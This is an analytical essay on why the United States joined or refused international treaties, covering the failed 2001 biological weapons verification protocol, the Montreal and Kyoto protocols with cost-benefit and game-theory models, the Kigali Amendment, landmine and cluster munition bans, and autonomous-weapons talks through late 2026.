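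By 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages in brackets. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Under his text, countries would declare their most important biological sites, and a new organisation would visit some of them at random. The organisation could also ask for clarification when a declaration looked wrong and investigate suspected violations.

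### The American case against the protocol

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected the compromise in Geneva on 25 July 2001. He said that no change to the text would make it acceptable, because the model used for chemical weapons did not work for biological weapons (*U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives*, State Department International Information Programs, 2001).

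Mahley's argument began with the number of sites. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so factories need special equipment to handle them, and for economic reasons there are few such factories. Inspectors can therefore list them and visit them regularly, and any plant a government has not declared is suspicious in itself. But almost any biological facility of reasonable size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, "if not the tens of thousands", and said it changed often.

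Random inspections are much less likely to catch a cheat when there are more possible sites. Suppose inspectors visit 50 sites a year at random, and a visit always exposes cheating. If there are 200 possible sites, a cheat has a 75 percent chance of escaping each year but only about a 6 percent chance of escaping for ten years (0.75^10). If there are 10,000 possible sites, the chance of escaping for ten years is about 95 percent. Reducing it to about 6 percent would take 2,500 visits a year.

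Under the protocol, countries would have declared only some of the possible sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". He added that most of the visits would have taken place in the countries least likely to cheat, since those countries had most of the world's biological industry.

Pearson and colleagues replied that the protocol covered only the most relevant sites, and that surveys of those had produced much smaller numbers than Mahley's: 30 to 50 in Canada, 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. They also pointed out that the chemical convention has gaps of its own. A plant does not have to be declared if it could make a listed chemical but doesn't, or if it makes less than a set amount.

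Both counts can be right. Mahley counted the places where a government could make weapons, while the Bradford paper counted those it would have to declare. The smaller number makes the system affordable, but a government that wanted to cheat could work in an undeclared laboratory. Another country would have to learn of the laboratory and request an investigation to catch it.

The critics were also right that biology differs from chemistry only in degree. The chemical convention covers thousands of ordinary plants, most of which inspectors seldom visit, and Iraq produced chemical agents only when it needed them instead of keeping large stocks. But the difference is large. Ward (2004) notes in *The BWC Protocol* that a few kilograms of a biological agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people, and that equipment filling a single room might produce enough. A state would not need a stockpile,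 because it could take over a legitimate factory and grow the germs within days.

The Bradford paper argued more convincingly that the right comparison was with the existing convention, under which governments had only patchy voluntary reports, press stories and intelligence to go on. Compulsory declarations would at least give them something to check. John Gee, deputy head of the OPCW, had said declarations under the chemical convention answered many questions governments had about each other.

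Pearson and colleagues then rated the protocol's power to deter cheating, scoring random visits "good" and investigations "high". These ratings were supporters' judgements, not measurements. Mahley argued that a visit could do harm even if it revealed nothing.

### Biodefence and business secrets

Countries that defend themselves against biological attack have to study the germs an enemy might use. The United States had the largest biodefence programme any participant in the talks had described, so Mahley argued it had the most to lose. Full declarations could show an enemy which threats American defences did not cover. But if the protocol let governments leave out sensitive biodefence work, a cheating government could use the same exemption to hide a weapons programme.

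Mahley also doubted that managed access would protect companies. In biotechnology, a plant's total capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can reveal why it is more efficient than its rivals. A company would have to cover so much that inspectors might become suspicious, and even then it could not be sure what they had learned. A competitor or a hostile government could also make a false accusation, which the company might be able to disprove only by revealing its secrets.

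The trade group for American drug companies opposed routine visits to its members under the biological weapons protocol, although four years earlier it had asked the Senate to approve the chemical convention. It probably changed its position because inspectors would now be visiting the companies' main business, and the protocol offered the companies little in return. Chemical companies had stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the chemical convention.

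However, there is not enough evidence to blame the drug companies for the refusal. Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, does not describe any industry campaign. He attributes the divided American position to factions inside the government. Some wanted a system like the one for chemical weapons, while others thought the comparison false. Pearson and colleagues report that the United States had already persuaded the negotiators to reduce the number of biodefence and production sites that countries would declare. If business secrets had been the only problem, further concessions might have solved it. Mahley instead rejected the whole approach, and his arguments about hidden laboratories and biodefence would have applied even if every company had supported it.

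He also objected that, even if the protocol worked, he could not predict with reasonable probability that the United States would become a party, because the text did not meet American requirements for ratification. He did not list those requirements, but he said the United States would not accept any weakening of its export controls. The Senate had insisted on the same thing in 1997.

### Would the talks have failed anyway?

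Ward argues that the United States only ended a negotiation that was already going to fail. He traces the problem to 1994, when governments agreed on a mandate with incompatible aims.

Russia wanted precise definitions of terms such as "biological weapon", along with fixed limits on the quantity of germs a site could hold without raising suspicion. The 1972 convention has no such limits and instead requires a country to have a peaceful reason for the types and amounts it holds. Ward suspected Russia of trying to create legal protection for a continuing weapons programme. Russian delegates also opposed investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, such as the one at Sverdlovsk.

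Many developing countries wanted help with laboratories and vaccine production. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to replace national export controls with common rules. Under their proposal, an exporter would have to grant a licence if the buyer's government promised to use the goods peacefully. If the exporter refused, a panel of experts could overrule it. Parties would also have to abandon the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which about 30 governments then coordinated controls on chemical and biological exports. Western governments replied that a written promise from a suspected violator gave little assurance, and that they might have to reveal secret intelligence to justify a refusal.

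Tóth's compromise left out most of these demands. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran called for a return to the old draft. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse an investigation on national security grounds, much like the right Congress had given the American president over chemical inspections.

The Bradford paper, by contrast, reports that in the two days before Mahley spoke, speakers representing more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks said Tóth's text should be the basis for a final decision. It describes a protocol as "within reach" and accuses the United States of inconsistency. In 1998 the United States had joined 28 other countries in supporting declarations, visits and investigations, and it had submitted only about 16 of the more than 450 working papers, compared with 44 from Britain.

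A country could accept the text as a basis for decisions and still want to change it. Mahley quoted delegates who, that same week, had demanded removing protections for business secrets and ending separate export controls. Their demands support Ward's view that serious disputes remained. But governments often give up such demands at the last moment, and Ward himself notes that a chairman's compromise had saved both the chemical convention and the test ban.

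If Ward is right, other countries might also have prevented a good protocol. That does not explain the American refusal, because Mahley had said that no changes would be enough for the United States to join.

Some governments wanted to continue without the United States, but Tóth decided that made little sense because the country had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, according to NTI. The chemical convention had been days from taking effect when the Senate voted, so other countries could make the United States choose between joining and being left out. The protocol, by contrast, was still a draft that needed consensus. At a review conference that ended in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year to avoid open failure.

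### Trump's AI proposal and the talks of 2025 and 2026

The parties now discuss verification in a working group that covers seven subjects, including scientific advice, aid and export issues. The group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

By then the United States seemed to have changed its position. On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, saw a political opening. In October the United States (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it wanted to develop "trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement and verification, and urged other countries to join.

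Thomas DiNanno, the official who later accused China of a secret nuclear test, presented the proposal in Geneva on 15 December. UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. CBW Events (2025) reported that many aspects of the proposal were unresolved, though DiNanno's presence showed that it had high-level attention. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, was more sceptical. It also reported that Russia had blocked the agenda of the annual meeting of parties that week.

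AI might help with part of the problem Mahley described by comparing trade records, scientific papers and satellite images to pick out a few suspicious laboratories among thousands. But inspectors would still have to enter a building to find out what was going on inside, and the host government would have to let them in. Better software would not settle how to protect biodefence work and business secrets during the visit. The problem is smaller where the sites are few and conspicuous, as the largest AI data centres are.

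Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures should cover attacks on agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI increases. This broader scope might make the convention more useful, but it would also mean more places to monitor.

When the working group met in August 2026, delegates made progress on a system for scientific advice. They remained deeply divided over export controls, as they had been in 2001, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some countries wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse risky sales. The group had five days of negotiation left to finish its report before a review conference in 2027.

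The last of the three sessions opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates the convention still provides no way to verify compliance.

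## The ozone treaty, the Kyoto Protocol and the cost of staying out

American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it limits members' trade with countries that have not joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, also restricts trade with non-members, and every country has joined it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, had no such restriction, and the United States never ratified it.

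The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol, so the trade penalty cannot be the whole explanation. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that the country joined Montreal and refused Kyoto mainly because of each treaty's expected costs and benefits for Americans.

### How the United States came to lead on ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from the sunlight that causes skin cancer. Americans used nearly half the world's CFCs at the time. They soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most aerosols.

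DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, at first disputed the science. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative". European governments resisted controls for longer, and Imperial Chemical Industries, a large British producer, heavily influenced Britain's position. In 1983 the United States proposed that other countries adopt its existing aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The talks reached a stalemate.

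In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. The following year DuPont, which had made progress on substitutes for CFCs, backed an international freeze on emissions, and it later pledged to stop making CFCs. Sunstein suggests that DuPont changed its position because it cared about its public image, CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers expected an advantage over foreign rivals in selling the substitutes. The producers wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty, because competitors in countries outside it could keep making CFCs.

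In the Reagan administration, the budget office was sceptical of strict controls and the EPA favoured them. The Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for a freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually their near elimination. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the argument by finding that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, even using industry's estimate of that cost.

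The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998, a compromise between an American proposal for a 95 percent cut and a European one for a freeze. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years, up to a limit, before making cuts. Parties also agreed to ban trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988.

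### Why the Senate opposed Kyoto

The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which set no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate limits for industrialised countries.

The Senate responded in July 1997, five months before the final talks in Kyoto, by voting 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. It said the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or that would limit American emissions without setting limits for developing countries in the same period.

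The Kyoto Protocol failed the second test. It required the United States to cut its emissions to 7 percent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012, but set no targets for China or India. American negotiators had asked the large developing countries to accept limits at a later date, but they refused. President Clinton signed the protocol in 1998 but promised not to send it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Congress barred the EPA from spending money to carry it out, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

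Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol did not meet the Senate's standard, because it gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. But Montreal put those countries on a schedule that ended in cuts, while Kyoto set no limits on their future emissions. Senators also had less reason to resent the delay under Montreal because the treaty cost the United States little.

Industry expected Kyoto's costs to be high. Burning fossil fuels produces about 98 percent of America's man-made carbon dioxide, so the limits would have affected power stations, transport and most factories. Unlike CFCs, which a few chemical companies could replace, coal and oil had no cheap substitute. American businesses strongly opposed the protocol, and an industry-funded study predicted that it would cost 2.4 million jobs and $2,700 a year for each household. An early Clinton administration analysis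 estimated that a household's energy bill would rise by only $70 to $110 a year, but the Energy Department projected that electricity prices could rise by 20 to 86 percent.

The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer traced much of the uncertainty to emissions trading, in which a country that exceeds its limit buys unused allowances from others. They put the total American cost at $91 billion with worldwide trading and $852 billion with none. Their most likely figure was $325 billion, which assumed trading only among industrialised countries.

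### Did the payoff decide both cases?

Sunstein compares that figure with the EPA's estimates for the Montreal Protocol.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol (billions of 1985 dollars) | Kyoto Protocol (billions of 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if all parties comply | 3,575 | 12 |
| Benefit if only the United States acts | 1,373 | About 0 |

On these numbers, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. Full compliance with Kyoto by every party would still have left it worse off, because the protocol would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100.

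Party politics explains the difference less well. A Republican president with little interest in environmental rules ratified the Montreal Protocol, while a Democratic administration did not even submit Kyoto to the Senate. Sunstein adds that many of the countries that accepted Kyoto gave up little. Russia, for example, promised to keep its emissions at their 1990 level when economic troubles had already cut them to 30 percent below that.

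Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. The figures do depend heavily on how much weight economists give to harm in the distant future. The EPA weighted such harm heavily, counting skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165. The same approach would have raised the estimated benefits of Kyoto, but they would have to be 27 times larger to match the costs in the table.

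A bigger problem is that Nordhaus and Boyer published their estimates in 2000, three years after the 95–0 vote, and the senators voted before Kyoto's text existed. Sunstein argues only that the senators had a rough sense that costs were high and benefits low. That is plausible, but the table is then only an illustration of their reasoning rather than a record of it.

By these estimates, Montreal was good for the world and Kyoto was not, which could mean that the United States was acting for the world's benefit. Sunstein considers this explanation but answers that the White House study of ozone counted only effects on Americans.

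The country's interest is harder to separate from its companies' interests, because both favoured Montreal and both seemed to oppose Kyoto. Europe's experience suggests that companies had an influence of their own. Europeans were also at risk of skin cancer, but their governments resisted strict controls for as long as their chemical producers did. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries had seen a market for substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out. New scientific evidence had also persuaded European leaders by then, so industry was probably not the only cause.

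### Barrett's participation game

Sunstein mostly takes the payoffs as given, but the economist Scott Barrett argues that a well-designed treaty can change them. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), he writes that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight.

No world government exists to force a state to join a treaty or obey it. A treaty therefore has to be what Barrett calls "self-enforcing" in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, meaning that each state must find it worthwhile to take part. Environmental treaties have difficulty meeting this condition because a state benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it makes any itself. A ban on trade with non-members gives states a separate reason to join.

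In a simple game, joining the treaty costs a state c and brings it a benefit of b. If it stays out, each existing party adds t to its trade losses. With n parties, the state gets b − c by joining and −tn by staying out. It benefits from other countries' cuts either way, so those cuts do not affect its choice. The state does better by joining once n is greater than (c − b)/t.

Suppose c is 10, b is 4 and t is 0.5. Joining then has a net cost of 6, so the tipping point is 6/0.5, or 12 parties.

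| Existing parties | Loss from staying out | Net cost of joining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Stay out |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | Stay out |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 13 | 6.5 | 6 | Join |
| 40 | 20 | 6 | Join |

The game can end with every state in the treaty or with none. No state wants to join first, but once 13 have joined, all the others want to follow.

Requiring a minimum number of ratifications removes the risk of ratifying first. If the treaty takes effect only after 13 states ratify, an early ratifier gives up nothing unless enough others follow. Once the treaty takes effect, each state outside does better by joining because there are already 13 parties. Each of the original 13 has only 12 partners, so it breaks even at first and comes out ahead when another state joins.

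The minimum number of ratifications needed to bring a treaty into force should be neither too low nor too high. With a minimum of five, as in the Moon Agreement, each founder would give up 6 to avoid a loss of only 2. A very high minimum would let a few reluctant states block the treaty, as they have with the test ban, which 44 listed states must ratify. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a group of small countries could not bring it into force alone.

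Kyoto also had a minimum participation requirement, but it did not penalise states that stayed out (t was zero in the game), so there was no tipping point to reach. Barrett concludes that the minimum did little to change what countries did.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a version of this game in the laboratory. Players voted on whether to link trade to contributions towards a shared benefit. Under one rule, a single vote linked them for everyone. Under the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Under this second rule, groups tried the link less often but were more likely to cooperate successfully when they did, and they earned more overall.

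Barrett and Dannenberg also cite evidence from the real treaty. Ulrich Wagner found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol caused other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. But the threat of lost trade was probably not enough for India and China. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India, which had planned to expand its CFC production, resisted at first. Both countries joined only after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs.

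According to Barrett, the parties never had to carry out the threat. The threat was credible because banning the trade served their own interests, by discouraging companies from moving CFC production to countries outside the treaty. Customs officers could also identify CFCs and the products that contained them. The parties considered banning goods made using CFCs but not containing them, but experts judged this unworkable.

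A climate treaty would face that harder problem with almost every product, since producing identical goods can cause very different emissions. Trade restrictions are easier to apply to a distinct physical product, such as a refrigerant or an advanced computer chip.

### When the holdout is too large to exclude

The game assumes that all states are alike. Suppose instead that one state has an economy 20 times larger than the others, so that c is 200 and b is 80, but its home market is so big that each party's refusal to trade still costs it only 0.5. Joining would then have a net cost of 120, so the tipping point would be 240 parties. There are fewer than 200 countries, so this state would stay out even if all the others joined.

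The other countries would also hurt themselves by excluding it, because they would lose their largest customer. Barrett warns that more severe trade penalties are less credible, and that penalties could start a trade war if the target thinks the treaty is unfair. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, the possibility of retaliation makes it more likely that staying out is every state's best choice.

In the 1980s, the United States was one of the countries making this threat. It had the largest CFC market, so its membership in the ozone treaty gave other countries more to lose by staying out. A similar penalty in the Kyoto Protocol would have had to be effective against the United States itself.

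Trade threats can sway large states too, however. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization found that they broke its rules. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

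The European threat was small compared with the American economy, but it fell on people whose votes the president needed. The trade limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention worked similarly. Exclusion can influence a large state when it hurts a group with political power, even if it barely affects the country as a whole. But Bush only had to give up tariffs on one product, whereas Kyoto would have required changes throughout the economy. A few threatened industries would probably not have outweighed all the industries that opposed it.

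### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce them. Under the Kigali Amendment, industrialised countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut them by 80 percent, and the rest have until 2047 to cut them by 85 percent, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

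The US Senate approved the amendment on 21 September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, five more than required. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, including their leader, Mitch McConnell (Friedman and Davenport, 2022, *Senate Ratifies Pact to Curb Broad Category of Potent Greenhouse Gases*). The Senate had again approved a treaty that let developing countries act later, this time on climate change.

Congress had made the vote easier in 2020 by giving the EPA the power to reduce HFCs. As with chemical weapons, the country had already committed itself at home. Ratification therefore had little direct domestic legal effect, according to *U.S. Senate Approves Kigali Amendments Governing HFC Emissions* (National Law Review, 2022).

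Manufacturers lobbied for the amendment because they expected to sell the next generation of refrigerants. They also wanted to avoid trade restrictions that the United States would have faced in the 2030s if it had stayed out, according to *US Senate Ratifies Kigali Amendment to Montreal Protocol*, from HRAI, a Canadian industry association. The industry estimated that the amendment would bring 33,000 American manufacturing jobs and $12.5 billion in investment, the IIR reported in *US Senate votes to ratify the Kigali Amendment*.

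A month earlier, the same Senate had passed a large climate and energy law only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie. Georgetown Law's *The Kigali Amendment* attributes the difference to the expected effects on business, since the amendment does not regulate fossil fuels. The comparison is loose, because the law also contained taxes and spending that Republicans opposed for other reasons, but it suggests that many Republicans would support a climate measure if industry wanted it.

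### Where the United States stands in late 2026

The United States is still a party to the Montreal Protocol and the Kigali Amendment, which 175 countries had ratified by October 2026, but it has withdrawn from most climate diplomacy. It completed its exit from the 2015 Paris Agreement in January, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026). On 27 February it gave notice that it was leaving the Framework Convention on Climate Change, effective a year later. The notice does not affect the ozone agreements, which belong to a separate convention.

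The Trump administration has also relaxed domestic rules on HFCs, giving companies more time to stop using them in commercial refrigeration. Eighteen states, Washington, D.C. and New York City sued in July, according to SEJ's *States, NYC Sue EPA For Relaxing Climate Rule Over Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). The delay does not by itself break the Kigali Amendment, which limits a country's total production and consumption of HFCs rather than their use in particular equipment.

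*EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that American manufacturers also objected to the delay. But in November, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) described a lawsuit by Alta Refrigeration, which says the EPA did not relax the rules enough, while industry groups argue that it relaxed them too much.

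## Landmines, cluster bombs and autonomous weapons

The Montreal Protocol used trade limits to pressure countries outside it. Supporters of the 1997 ban on antipersonnel landmines relied mainly on stigma, hoping a total ban would discredit the weapon even in countries that never joined. Any state could block a decision in the usual forum, so they wrote the treaty elsewhere. The United States, Russia, China and India stayed out. Governments now face a similar choice over autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

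### How the landmine ban left the consensus forum

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike. It has a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and its parties decide by consensus. In May 1996 they tightened the protocol on mines. Armies could still use antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but only if they were detectable. Outside fenced and guarded areas, at least 90 percent also had to self-destruct within 30 days. The United States, Russia, China and India all ratified these rules.

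Campaigners and a group of mostly small and medium-sized countries wanted a complete ban on mines. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. The Clinton administration preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus and where India had just blocked the nuclear test ban. Talks there made no progress, and in August 1997 the United States joined Axworthy's process, two weeks before the final negotiations in Oslo. Under the Oslo rules, two thirds of the states could adopt a text over the objections of the rest.

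American negotiators asked for five main changes:

- an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines helped to defend the South
- an exemption for antipersonnel mines that American forces scattered with antitank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them
- a delay of up to nine years before the main duties applied
- an easier way out for a country under attack
- stronger verification

Other delegations feared that a Korean exception would lead every government with a tense border to ask for its own. The exemption for mixed systems was just as difficult. The draft already allowed devices attached to or placed under an antitank mine to protect it from tampering. The United States wanted to allow devices placed near the mine as well, but these would explode when anyone stepped on them, like other antipersonnel mines.

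On 17 September Clinton announced that he would not sign, citing the safety of American troops. The conference adopted the treaty the next day, and 122 countries signed it that December. The treaty allows no reservations. Even with the Korean exception, the United States might not have joined, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted to keep the mixed systems.

Russia, China and India refused the treaty for similar military reasons, as all three had long land borders and large stocks of cheap mines. India said it could accept a ban once it had an affordable substitute for mines on its border with Pakistan. The Senate's two-thirds rule played little part in the American decision, since Clinton never signed the treaty. All four governments thought they might need mines, and the 1996 protocol allowed them to keep the weapons.

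### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which lie unexploded and injure civilians years later. When the CCW's parties could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway organised separate talks that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. The convention lets parties fight alongside allies that still use the weapon, which made it easier for NATO members to join.

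The United States then backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. More than 50 states opposed it in 2011, arguing that it would make newer models look legitimate. Because the CCW decides by consensus, these supporters of a stronger ban could block the protocol, which left the countries with the largest stocks under no specific limits on cluster munitions.

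The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons followed in 2017. A UN conference adopted it by 122 votes to 1, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks. By October 2025 it had 74 parties, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and none of them has nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | Could one state block the text? | Main effect | United States, Russia, China and India |
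|---|---|---|---|
| CCW mines protocol (revised 1996) | Yes | Limits antipersonnel mines | All joined |
| Landmine ban (1997) | No | Bans antipersonnel mines | None joined |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | No | Bans nearly all cluster munitions | None joined |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition (2017) | No | Bans nuclear weapons | None joined |

The decision rule does not fully explain this pattern, because the agreements also differed in what they required. The major powers would probably have refused a total ban on landmines wherever other countries had written it. Countries could agree on a full ban in the consensus forum when the weapon mattered less to the major powers. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and all four countries later joined the ban.

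### Did the bans change the countries that stayed out?

The best evidence that they did comes from landmines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, but Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual survey, now counts about a dozen producers. The legal trade has almost disappeared. The United States has not produced antipersonnel mines since 1997, and since the 1991 Gulf War its forces are known to have used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002.

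Some of this restraint began before the treaty. Congress halted American exports in 1992, and Russia announced limits on its exports in 1994. The treaty cannot have caused those decisions, although the campaign that led to it may have. The United States also fought most of its later wars far from home, against enemies it was unlikely to stop with minefields.

American policy has changed repeatedly:

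- 1998: Clinton said the United States would join by 2006 if the military found substitutes.
- 2004: George W. Bush dropped that goal.
- 2014: Barack Obama limited the use of antipersonnel mines to the Korean peninsula.
- 2020: Donald Trump removed the limit.
- 2022: Joe Biden restored it, but in 2024 he agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.
- 2025: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy.

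The treaty influenced some of these presidents. Obama and Biden both presented their policies as bringing the country closer to it, and both kept the exception that Clinton had failed to obtain. But any president can reverse such a policy.

Other countries have shown less restraint in war. India and Pakistan mined their border during their 2001–02 crisis, and Russia has laid antipersonnel mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. Stigma seems to have discouraged countries outside the treaties from making, selling and casually using these weapons, but it has had much less effect on governments that thought they needed them in a major war. There is even less sign that the nuclear treaty has changed what nuclear-armed states do.

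### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Until 2025 no country had left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they argued that they could not give up a weapon Russia was using against Ukraine. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had since destroyed about a million mines. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025.

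The withdrawal clause may have affected the timing of withdrawals. A country must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The rule keeps parties from abandoning the ban when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which other parties said the treaty did not allow.

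About 160 countries remain in the treaty. In December 2025 the General Assembly backed it by 159 votes to 1, with only Russia opposed and 19 countries abstaining, the United Nations reported. The withdrawals therefore do not show that the ban has collapsed, but they do show that a major power's absence is hardest on its neighbours. Parties far from Russia could keep their promise with little risk, while those near it had to consider facing Russian mines without any of their own.

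### The two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons

The CCW's parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those designed or used to target people. It would limit the others by type of target, area and length of use, and require human supervision.

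Those rules would let a navy keep a gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, provided the crew supervised it and could switch it off. They would prohibit an army from sending a drone to search a town for people who looked like fighters and attack them without further orders.

The United States mostly wants each country to set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves commanders considerable freedom. Russia also says existing law is enough. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes both countries as wanting more freedom to develop the weapons.

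China has said it supports a ban, but it defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2018 paper it described them as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to expand their own capabilities. Few armies would want a weapon they could not switch off, so China would give up little under such a ban. India has called a binding treaty premature and wants to keep the discussion in the CCW, where it has a veto.

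### What the General Assembly votes show

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block its resolutions, but they do not bind states. Its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Russia and India voted against it, China abstained and the United States voted in favour.

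The next year's resolution moved part of the discussion outside the CCW by setting up talks in New York that were open to all states, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reported. Ninety-six countries attended in May 2025. The resolution passed later that year asked the CCW's parties to finish preparing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", but it did not order another round of the New York talks. The same campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called that omission disappointing.

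The second Trump administration opposed even this milder text. The full Assembly adopted it in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with the United States joining Russia and Israel in voting against it and China abstaining again. India neither voted against it nor abstained, but its position may not have changed much, since the resolution sent the work back to the forum India preferred.

A government can vote against a resolution without rejecting the idea behind it. That same day the Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States voted no, although it had agreed with China in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France, which have made similar promises, also voted no.

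Support for action on autonomous weapons has remained broad. When the committee voted on the subject again in 2026, 163 countries were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But these totals overstate support for a treaty, because the resolutions have asked only for reports, discussions and preparation. In September 2025, just 42 countries told the CCW's expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft.

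### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The expert group agreed on a text in September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called it an important step, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW's Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, could then decide to start formal negotiations.

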